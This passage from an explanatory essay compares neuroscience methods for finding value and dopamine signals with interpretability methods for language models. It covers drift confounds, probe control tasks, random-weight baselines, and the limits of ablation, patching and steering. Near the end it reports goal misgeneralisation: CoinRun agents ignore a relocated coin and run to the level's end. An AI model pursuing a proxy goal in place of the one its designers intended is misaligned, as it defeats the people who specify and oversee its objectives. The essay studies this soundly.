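In this example, ab is 0.9604, so the 1,000 points are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.06 in absolute value with 1,000 independent points, and about 0.44 with 20. A researcher who uses the 0.06 threshold anyway will find a "significant" correlation in most pairs of unrelated series.

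| Correlation between neighbours | Effective number of points | Correct threshold | False matches at a threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both series | 1,000 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.5 in both | 600 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 0.9 in both | 105 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 0.98 in both | 20 | 0.44 | 78% |
| 0.98 in one, 0 in the other | 1,000 | 0.06 | 5% |

If only one series changes slowly, ab is zero and the ordinary test works. So an experimenter can remove the problem by varying the reward probability at random from trial to trial, however much the neurons drift.

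Collecting more data doesn't remove the false matches. Ten times as many points would be equivalent to about 200 independent ones instead of 20, but the ordinary correlation threshold would also fall, from 0.06 to 0.02, and 78% of unrelated pairs would still pass. Random walks are worse because they don't settle around an average level, so longer recordings are expected to produce more false matches. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the proportion of false value neurons did not fall.

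### What survived stricter tests

Their main remedy was to compare each neuron's activity with the values from other sessions as well as its own. A real value neuron should match its own session's values best, while a neuron whose activity merely drifts should match other sessions' values about as well. In simulations, the test detected 29% of the true value neurons, and about 10% of random walks passed, which is the rate expected by chance.

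Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied the stricter test to the recordings from the rats' nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, this time with the values from the rats' own task. The standard test had classified 32% of these neurons as action-value neurons, and the stricter one classified 3.6%. Chance alone would give about 2% at the threshold they used here. The stricter test misses some real signals, as the simulations showed, but far too few to explain the drop.

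Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own earlier recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. They simulated neurons that drifted about as much as their real ones, which was much less than a random walk. The ordinary test wrongly identified just over 10% of the simulated neurons as value neurons, when they expected 5%. Adjusting for each neuron's firing on the previous three trials brought the rate back to about 5%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found that a similar adjustment failed on random walks and on unrelated recordings, so whether it works seems to depend on the kind of drift.

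Shin and colleagues then used four stricter tests, all of which gave about 5% false matches in simulation. The first compared each neuron with other sessions, as before. The second used simulated sessions based on the same animal's behaviour. The other two scrambled the timing of a neuron's fluctuations while preserving how strong and how slow they were. In the last three tests, the proportion of action-value neurons was above chance in seven of the eight areas, all except the dorsolateral striatum, which is the upper outer part of the striatum, the structure at the centre of the dispute. The first test identified fewer value neurons, but still more than chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

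They argue that comparing sessions is too strict for their experiments. The better side switched at every block, and blocks always lasted about 40 trials, so values on different days tended to rise and fall at the same times. A real value neuron would therefore match another day's values fairly well too. The objection is reasonable, but we can't use it to tell which of the neurons excluded by the stricter test were real value neurons. On balance, signals related to action value seem to exist in much of the rat brain, but in fewer neurons than the ordinary test suggested.

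### Value or policy?

Like drift, policy signals can produce false value neurons. An animal's policy, here the probability that it will choose each action, also depends on reward, and a learner can improve its policy without calculating any values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, which directly adjusted its choice probabilities after every reward. They gave it neurons that represented these probabilities, and the standard test classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

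A policy neuron's firing should vary with both action values, in opposite directions, because the learner tends to choose the better of the two actions. But firing is noisy, so often only one of the two relationships passes the threshold, and the standard test then wrongly counts the other as absent. Only 14% of the policy neurons passed the threshold for both values with opposite signs. Including the animal's actual choice in the analysis hardly helped, because 36% of the policy neurons still passed as value neurons.

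The proposed correction uses the sum and the difference of the two values. The simulated experiment had these four pairs of reward probabilities:

| Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Across the four pairs, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron follows only the difference, but a neuron for the value of action 1 follows both. The researchers simulated an experiment in which a colour marked each pair and the colours came in random order, then tested the neurons once the learner had learned all four pairs. They classified a neuron as a value neuron only if it varied with both the sum and the difference. This test identified 32% of the true value neurons and misclassified 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the random walks.

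Shin and colleagues also checked whether the neurons they recorded varied with the sum or difference of the action values. Most action-value neurons varied with one or both, and at most 23% in any area varied with neither. The pattern was similar in monkeys whose task changed the values at random from trial to trial, so drift can't explain it. They conclude that single neurons carry mixtures of these quantities. Their tests still found value-related activity, but gave less support to the idea that individual neurons each represent the value of one action.

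The same confusion between policy and value is likely in a language model, because the hidden state is used to compute the next-token probabilities, which are the model's policy. Comparing the model with random data won't resolve it, since a trained model's policy depends on reward.

### Activity along a written answer

Drift is also a danger when researchers track a language model's hidden states through a long answer. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so many coordinates of the hidden states can change gradually. The chance that the answer will be correct usually changes gradually too, and researchers often estimate it only once per paragraph. A thousand tokens from one answer may therefore amount to only a few dozen independent observations.

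Suppose a layer has 3,584 coordinates that are unrelated to value and drift independently, each as slowly as the series in the example. Over 1,000 tokens, about 2,800 of them would pass the ordinary threshold of 0.06. The best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.7 with the chance of success, and its plot would look convincing. Real coordinates drift at different speeds and are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem.

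Using many answers helps because the drift in one answer is unrelated to the drift in another. It doesn't help with changes that every answer shares. Most answers begin by restating the problem and end with a conclusion, so anything that varies with position in the text will follow a similar pattern in all of them.

### Probes that learn their own task

A probe can also produce a signal by itself if it is flexible enough to memorise its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a list of 45 tags, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising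 each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the largest one could learn almost any labelling of the words. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes it easier to identify the word itself.

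A control for a value probe can use this design only if the random labels belong to something that recurs, such as a topic or a position in the answer. The word "dog" turns up in new sentences, so a probe that has memorised its random tag gets it right again. But a mathematics problem usually appears only once. If each problem had its own random label, every probe would score at chance on new problems, however much it could memorise.

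*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state taken from the reasoning would recover the correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers gave all states at a position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the effect of position and removed everything else. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position alone didn't explain their success.

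Low selectivity doesn't prove that information is missing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies the word already contains most of what a probe needs to look up its random tag, whereas control tasks assume that the state can't contain the answer to a random labelling.

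### Signals in networks that have learned nothing

Control tasks test only the probe, but researchers can test a whole analysis by running it on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the XOR experiments, takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the thousands of tests involved.

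The paper compares probes on trained networks with the same probes on 100 randomised copies. In the first experiment, probes used the hidden states of the language model BERT to predict whether each of 1,000 film reviews was favourable. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks.

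A random network can do this well because its hidden states still carry information about the words in the input. If a review contains "terrible", the word affects the hidden state in a consistent way that a probe can learn to detect. The trained network may well contain the same information, so a probe's success doesn't show that training put it there.

The paper's third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how a small language model, Pythia-160m, represented their names. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored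 about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe what activated each one. They scored each description by how well it could identify the tokens that activated the feature in other text.

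In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored higher. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. This suggests the interpretable features came from regularities in the text, which a random network preserves and the control removes.

The features were less interesting in the random networks, though, where they mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

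Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four common autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

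These results matter for value signals because visible signs of trouble in an answer can predict failure. A feature that responds to the "wait" in "wait, that's wrong" would track the falling chance of success, and an autoencoder could find that feature in a network with random weights that was given the same answer.

### Four comparisons for a value signal

Researchers can test a claimed value signal against each of these errors, as long as they repeat the whole search for each test, including the choice of layer and neurons. Otherwise they would compare the best of thousands of real candidates with an ordinary random one.

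The obvious first comparison is with an untrained network. It can't generate sensible answers, so it should be given the trained model's answers. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of doing better than all 20 networks with different random weights. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the place-name experiment, makes the comparison harder to pass and shows whether the layers above them add anything.

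To test for overfitting and chance matches found by searching, researchers can give each answer the outcome of a different answer and retrain the probe. They should move whole outcomes between answers, because shuffling values between tokens would destroy the slow changes that cause false matches. One laboratory had earlier shuffled neurons' firing between trials within a block, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that this still produced false value neurons.

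Researchers can test for drift by comparing a model's activity on one problem with the reward record from another, where the reward record is the estimated chance of success at each point in an answer. A real value signal should match its own problem's record best. The objection about similar sessions applies here too, because if nearly every record rises towards the end, the wrong record will also fit well. The test would be fairer if it included both successes and failures of similar length.

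The remaining comparison is a probe for an unrelated quantity that changes about as slowly as value, such as an artificial random drift added to each answer. Nothing in the hidden states can predict that drift in a new answer. If the probe predicts it anyway, the training and test tokens probably came from the same answers, and a good score for value could have the same cause. Probes for real quantities, such as the average word length over the last hundred tokens, show whether the "value" neurons respond to slow changes in general. Xu and colleagues found almost no overlap between their value neurons and neurons from a probe for the next token, but the next token changes at every step, so this doesn't rule out a general response to slow change.

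## Does switching a signal on or off show what it represents?

Slow drift and chance matches can't explain an experiment's result if the researcher decides when the signal occurs. If researchers stimulate dopamine neurons in randomly chosen rats, and those rats learn more than the others, the stimulation caused the extra learning. So experiments that switch neurons on or off seem more decisive than recordings.

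Switching a signal on or off shows what effects it has, but this doesn't establish what it represents. A fire alarm empties a building whether smoke, heat or a person set it off, so ringing it and watching everyone leave doesn't reveal what it detects. Similarly, theories that disagree about what normally causes a burst of dopamine can predict the same response to an artificial one.

### Learning that blocking should prevent

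Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) based the experiment in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* on blocking, in which an animal that already expects a reward learns little about an added cue. If dopamine is the prediction error that is missing when the reward is expected, an artificial burst of dopamine at the moment of the reward should make the animal learn about that cue.

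The rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and a laser stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons for one second with each delivery of sugar water. One control group received the stimulation between trials instead. Another received the laser light but lacked the protein that makes the neurons respond to it.

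The next day, the researchers presented the lamp alone, without sugar or stimulation. On the first presentation, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time in the port than either control group. Over all three presentations, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The study is good evidence that dopamine at the time of a reward can cause learning, but much weaker evidence that the dopamine represents a prediction error, because at least four other explanations predict the same result.

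One alternative explanation is that the stimulation was pleasant, so the rats received more reward than they expected and had a real prediction error. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. They also argue that the rats can't have linked the lamp to the stimulation separately from the sugar, because separate errors for each cue would make blocking impossible. I find this argument weak. A rat could keep separate predictions for sugar and for stimulation, much as the rats in Garr's experiment did for grain pellets and sugar water. The sound had never predicted stimulation, so it would not have blocked the rats from learning that the lamp did.

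ANCCR also predicts learning about the lamp, since extra dopamine would mark the sugar as an event whose causes are worth finding. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* offers another possible explanation. It describes three experiments in which cues that preceded stimulation did not gain value, but rats associated them with whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward. A rat that associates the lamp with sugar would go to the port even if the lamp had no value of its own. Finally, dopamine might set how much the rat learns from an error that arises elsewhere. If the sugar was still slightly surprising, extra dopamine would have made the rat learn more from that surprise.

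### Error or prediction at the cue?

A 2020 experiment tested whether the dopamine burst that follows a cue is a prediction error or the prediction of reward itself. The two are almost equal when the cue appears, but the brain would use the error immediately, to learn about whatever came before the cue, and the prediction later, to compare with the reward.

Sixteen rats learned that a visual cue, A, predicted a reward. The researchers could silence the rats' dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before A. In one part of the experiment, a new sound came before A and no reward followed. Rats normally learn to respond to such a sound through second-order conditioning, because it predicts A. In the other part, a new sound accompanied A and the reward followed, so A should have blocked learning about the sound.

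| What the burst at A represents | Learning about a sound before A | Blocking of a sound presented with A |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Lost | Intact |
| Prediction of reward | Lost | Lost |
| Result | Reduced | Intact |

Only the blocking part of the experiment could distinguish the two readings, because both predict the loss of second-order conditioning. If the silencing had removed the prediction, the reward would have surprised the rats and they would have learned about the accompanying sound. But they responded to that sound no more than to a comparison sound for which the silencing came between trials.

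This is better evidence than stimulation alone because the two readings predicted different results, but it has limits. The blocking result depends on finding no difference in 16 rats. The silencing ended two seconds into a ten-second cue, so dopamine could still have carried a prediction later in the cue. The experiment also doesn't distinguish TD learning from ANCCR, in which dopamine at A would prompt the rat to learn what causes A. Finally, silencing doesn't always prevent learning, as Jeong's test with two tones showed.

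### The same neurons, opposite effects

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) found in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that the effect of stimulation can reverse with its strength. Nine untrained mice heard a tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended. Over several days, they learned to start licking before the water arrived, which let them collect it sooner. The mice with the largest early dopamine responses to water later prepared for it least (correlation −0.85). If these responses were the errors that drive learning, larger ones should have led to more learning.

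Coddington and colleagues propose that the mice adjusted their behaviour directly, according to how quickly they collected the water compared with what they expected. In their model, this performance error comes from elsewhere and dopamine sets the learning rate:

change in behaviour = learning rate × performance error

When the performance error is negative, extra dopamine should have opposite effects depending on whether it raises the learning rate or adds to the error. A mouse that has already started licking expects to collect the water quickly, so it is more likely to fall short of that expectation than to beat it. Suppose its error is −0.2 and its learning rate is 0.1, so its tendency to prepare falls by 0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the tendency falls by 0.04. If it instead adds 0.5 to the error, the error becomes 0.3 and the tendency rises by 0.03.

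The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons for 0.15 seconds as the water arrived, which roughly doubled the natural response. Five mice that were stimulated only on trials when they had just licked ended up licking less before the water than unstimulated mice. Six others that were stimulated only when they had not licked ended up licking more. A signal that reinforced the preceding behaviour would have had the opposite effect.

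When Coddington and colleagues used stronger stimulation for half a second, four new mice that received it after licking ended up licking more. To explain this, the researchers had to assume that strong stimulation changes the error as well as the learning rate. The reversal makes older experiments harder to interpret. Steinberg's stimulation lasted a full second, and nobody had compared it with the natural response to sugar in awake rats, so it may have caused learning in a way that natural dopamine doesn't.

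There is also evidence against the learning-rate account. Coddington and colleagues also paired a flash of light with stimulation and no water. After about 750 trials, ten mice that received reward-sized stimulation had no dopamine response to the flash, while seven mice that received much stronger stimulation did. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, ran a similar test with an odour, but they matched the stimulation to a larger drop of water and trained some mice for up to 30 days. In their test, a dopamine response to the odour did develop, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation was omitted. Both effects were only about 5% of the size of the response to unexpected water, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed them.

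In *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople used the fact that animals learn faster when their environment changes often. If dopamine reflected the learning rate, its responses should vary with how fast the rats were learning. They report that dopamine followed prediction errors but not learning rates. This counts against a general learning-rate account, but it doesn't explain why brief stimulation after licking made Coddington's mice lick less.

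### Does dopamine change behaviour directly?

Researchers usually judge what an animal has learned by what it does. If dopamine also has an immediate effect on behaviour, a change in behaviour may not reflect any learning.

In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed five studies of mice that licked after an odour that predicted water. Mice licked more on trials when the odour triggered more dopamine. In the 14 mice from Qian's experiment, the correlation between dopamine and licking averaged 0.33 on the last day of the original training, when the odour's value should have been nearly constant. Licking also tended to increase just after spontaneous peaks in dopamine between trials, except in the phase when a second odour signalled extra water.

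These correlations could have a common cause, since an alert mouse might release more dopamine and also lick more. Silencing dopamine can test this, but if researchers silence it on many trials in a row, the mouse may learn a lower value for the odour and lick less for that reason. If they silence it on random trials instead, the odour has about the same value on silenced and ordinary trials, so a difference in licking must come from dopamine on that trial. In the only such experiment Hennig and colleagues know of, mice licked less on the silenced trials. The same happened in simulations where the prediction error drove licking directly, but not in simulations where only value drove it.

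Steinberg's main result avoids this problem because the test took place a day later, without stimulation. Another experiment, in which plain water replaced the sugar water, is harder to interpret. Stimulation kept rats visiting the port when the controls gave up. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still reached the port sooner than the controls but no longer spent more time there, so at least part of the original effect may have been a direct effect of the stimulation. When the researchers left out the liquid, both differences lasted until the next day.

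In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) studied mice that pushed a lever with one paw to earn water. On about 30% of trials, the researchers either silenced dopamine neurons for two seconds or stimulated them for one second. Neither directly changed the speed or size of the pushes. Weak stimulation or an insensitive task is unlikely to explain this result, because the same stimulation could reinforce behaviour in these mice, and they pushed harder when the researchers raised the requirement for earning water.

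The mice still needed some dopamine to push hard. Destroying the dopamine neurons that serve the pushing paw weakened the pushes, and the Parkinson's drug levodopa restored their strength. A sensor showed that the drug raised dopamine steadily without bringing back its usual brief fluctuations, so those fluctuations didn't set how hard the mice pushed.

Liu and colleagues measured the force of movements that mice started on their own, while Hennig and colleagues measured how many licks a cue prompted, so their results don't contradict each other. But even for licking, the evidence is mixed. When Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at the tone on random trials, licking stayed at 2.3 licks per second. Perhaps losing dopamine weakens the response to a cue but extra dopamine doesn't strengthen it. The 2026 paper *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* reports that the vigour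 of reaching movements reflects prediction error, but this correlation doesn't show that dopamine sets the vigour.

### Tracing how the signal is computed

Campbell and colleagues also intervened earlier in the circuit. They stimulated D1 neurons, which are cells in the striatum that have the D1 dopamine receptor and influence the dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In mice with no training in the task, this caused a burst of dopamine followed by delayed inhibition, which is close to what the TD formula predicts if D1 neuron activity represents value.

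Suppose value jumps from 0 to 10, stays there for several steps and returns to 0, with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 at the jump, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on each step while value stays at 10, and 0 − 10 = −10 at the end. A circuit that only detected change would give 10, 0 and −10, so the steady period distinguishes the two. Dopamine stayed below its resting level during long periods of constant stimulation, and was lower with stronger stimulation, as the TD formula predicts.

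The researchers used seven patterns of stimulation, including gradual rises and falls. They described the circuit with a filter that adds recent D1 activity and subtracts slightly earlier activity. The filter explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data they had not used to fit it. They estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second from the firing of dopamine neurons. Masset's group had estimated 0.56 from mice waiting for real rewards, but another group estimated about 0.9.

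Stimulating the dopamine neurons themselves shows only what happens after the signal. Campbell and colleagues instead controlled the input, so they could work out the rule that converts it into dopamine, whereas researchers in the dispute over ramps had to guess the shape of a value curve. The rule also makes predictions for patterns nobody has tried, so it leaves a modeller less freedom than a theory fitted to each new task.

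But the circuit would perform the same subtraction on any input. If the D1 neurons represented movement, the result would be an error-like signal about movement. Two other experiments connect the input to value. When mice learned that an odour predicted stimulation of their dopamine fibres, D1 neurons came to respond more to the odour, but not to the stimulation itself. The researchers then used a drug to inactivate this part of the striatum in mice trained with water instead of stimulation. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to expected water grew, while the response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the drug removed the prediction of reward.

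Namboodiri told The Transmitter that these results do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because it also calculates a difference between the current state and the previous one. His point is fair about the general form of the calculation, but the main subtraction in the original ANCCR equations compares a cue's memory trace at rewards with its baseline, not one moment with the next. ANCCR's defenders would still need to show that their model predicts the burst, the lower level during constant stimulation and the dip at the end. Kauê Costa objected in the same article that the researchers measured facial movements and did not show that the stimulation changes an animal's choices.

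### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers can change one number in a language model's hidden state at one token and leave the rest unchanged. This is far more precise than stimulating a brain, but they can still misinterpret the result.

Ablation can damage much more than the quantity it is supposed to remove. Before each layer uses the hidden state, many language models divide every coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates. Suppose one of 3,584 coordinates is 100 and the others are about 1 in size. The root mean square is then about 1.95. If researchers set the large coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, so every other coordinate becomes almost twice as large as before when it reaches the next computation. The model might then fail at mathematics even if the missing coordinate had nothing to do with value. This could explain Xu and colleagues'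 ablation results, because some of their value neurons have unusually large activations.

Patching is less destructive. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy only the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents value from one run into the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that even if the model then behaves as if the value had changed, it may not represent value in that part.

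A hypothetical network has three hidden numbers, a, b and c. Both a and c equal the value of the situation, while b is always zero. The output is 2b + c, so a has no effect on it. Researchers patch the direction that weights a and b equally, copying the activation along it from a situation worth 6 into one worth 2.

| | a | b | c | Output (2b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation worth 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
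| Situation worth 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Situation worth 2 after the patch | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The patch works perfectly, but through a route the network doesn't normally use. The difference of 4 comes from a, which does not affect the output. The patch splits this difference between a and b, which activates the normally inactive b. It does not change c, the number that normally carries value to the output. Patching a alone or b alone would have revealed the problem, because neither patch changes the output.

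Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in real language models, including on a factual recall task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject sensible explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The dispute is partly about how often the problem occurs. Neither side's argument shows that a successful patch is sufficient evidence by itself. Makelov and colleagues also give an example in which earlier work on the circuit supports the patch.

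Steering has a similar problem to Coddington's experiments, because a large artificial signal may do something that the natural signal never does. For example, Demircan and colleagues multiplied a TD feature by −10, which pushed it far outside its normal range. Researchers can measure how much a pattern varies in ordinary text, steer within that range, and check that the effect grows steadily with steering strength and doesn't change direction.

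Steering can also change what a model writes without changing any estimate of value. A pattern that makes the text sound more confident might reduce backtracking only because confident writers rarely backtrack. To tell whether the pattern represents value, researchers need an intervention for which the rival explanations predict effects that differ in sign, size or timing.

Suppose a model can either submit its current answer or keep working to look for a better one. Increasing a signal should make the model keep working if the signal represents the value of continuing, and submit if it represents confidence in the current answer. The size of the effect is also informative, because the same increase in the value of continuing should matter most when the two options are almost equally good. Timing can help identify an error signal that a model uses to learn from its prompt. Increasing such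 a signal just after the model sees the result of an action should make the model more likely to repeat that action later, with less effect on actions it took much earlier.

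## Does a value signal show that a model has a goal?

Even if researchers change a signal and a model's choices shift exactly as predicted, they may not have found a goal. A system can predict success, predict reward or act to bring about an outcome without being able to do the other two.

| System | Predicts success | Predicts reward | Acts to bring about an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that estimates whether a half-written proof will turn out correct | Yes | No | No |
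| A network that predicts essay marks from examiners who favour length | No | Yes | No |
| A thermostat | No | No | Yes |

The proof network's estimates would stay the same if examiners began to reward short proofs instead of correct ones. The essay network predicts a high mark for a long essay that misses the question. A thermostat makes no predictions, but it runs the heating longer when somebody opens a window and stops sooner when somebody lowers the setting. Xu and colleagues found value neurons even in a model never trained with reinforcement learning, so those neurons are so far evidence only that a model predicts success.

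### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning have a standard way to tell a goal from a habit. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When they returned the lever, pressing it delivered no pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed it less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

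The lever had to be empty because, if it had still delivered the pellets, the rats could have learned by trial and error to stop pressing it. Without pellets, a rat can stop only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad.

Laboratories still use much the same procedure. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, rats that had worked for sugar water drank it freely for 30 minutes on each of three days. Half then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the rest received saline. In the ten-minute tests that followed, the rats had the lever but got no sugar. Another version makes the rats full instead of ill. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, rats ate or drank as much as they liked of one reward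 for an hour, then chose between two levers. If a rat presses 30 times for the other reward and 10 times for the one it has just had, its score is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. A rat acting purely from habit scores about zero.

A habit can continue after its reward loses value. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats trained for a long time to press for a reward pressed about as much as controls after the researchers had paired the reward with nausea. The same result could occur if the rats had not developed an aversion to the reward, but *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing yet visited the food tray less often. These rats clearly wanted the food less, but only their tray visits depended on its current value.

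A TD learner can fail this test even when its value signal works correctly. Suppose pressing a lever brings a pellet 90% of the time and a pellet is worth 1, so the learner stores a value of 0.9 for pressing. Illness then makes a pellet worth 0. A learner that multiplies the chance of a pellet by the pellet's current worth immediately gets 0, but the TD learner's stored value stays at 0.9 until it presses again and gets less reward than it predicted. A signal that matches learned value may therefore reflect a habit rather than a goal.

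### Can an animal choose without values?

A goal may not need a value signal either. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, economic models of choice assume that a decision-maker compares all its options on a single common scale. In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned whether the brain normally uses such a scale.

Hayden and Niv point out that economists infer value from choices. Someone who always takes the larger fruit, and the riper one if the sizes are equal, chooses consistently, so an economist can assign numbers to the fruits that predict every choice, even though the person never calculated a number. Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do in each situation, much as a language model trained with GRPO learns without a critic. If so, neurons that seem to represent value may reflect something that varies with it, such as attention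 or the coming action.

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This is close to a devaluation test on a neuron. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews brain imaging that found activity nearby that tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces, as a common scale should, although the article questions whether such a scale exists. There is also causal evidence. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the area linked the values of offers to an animal's choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes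 to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the area helps to compare values.

Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex have given less support for its role in choice. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect in one part of the area, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of lesions and inactivation as conflicting. Several other regions also carry value signals and might make up for the loss.

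The devaluation test limits how far the sceptical argument can go. The rats had never pressed the lever after the pellets made them ill, so the illness could not have changed any stored tendency to press. They must have represented the pellets and whether they still wanted them. But this doesn't require a common scale of value, because a rat could just reject food that once made it sick. A model could likewise pursue an outcome without containing anything that a search for value neurons would find.

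### The critic and the coin

In an artificial agent, researchers can compare the value signal with what the agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong thing.

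Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

PPO's critic had also learned to predict value from something other than the coin. Across 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not change them significantly. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that pursued high estimates should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

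The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the agent moved right. All three coincided throughout training, so training didn't distinguish between them. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have given the wrong answer, even though the researchers had trained the critic to estimate value.

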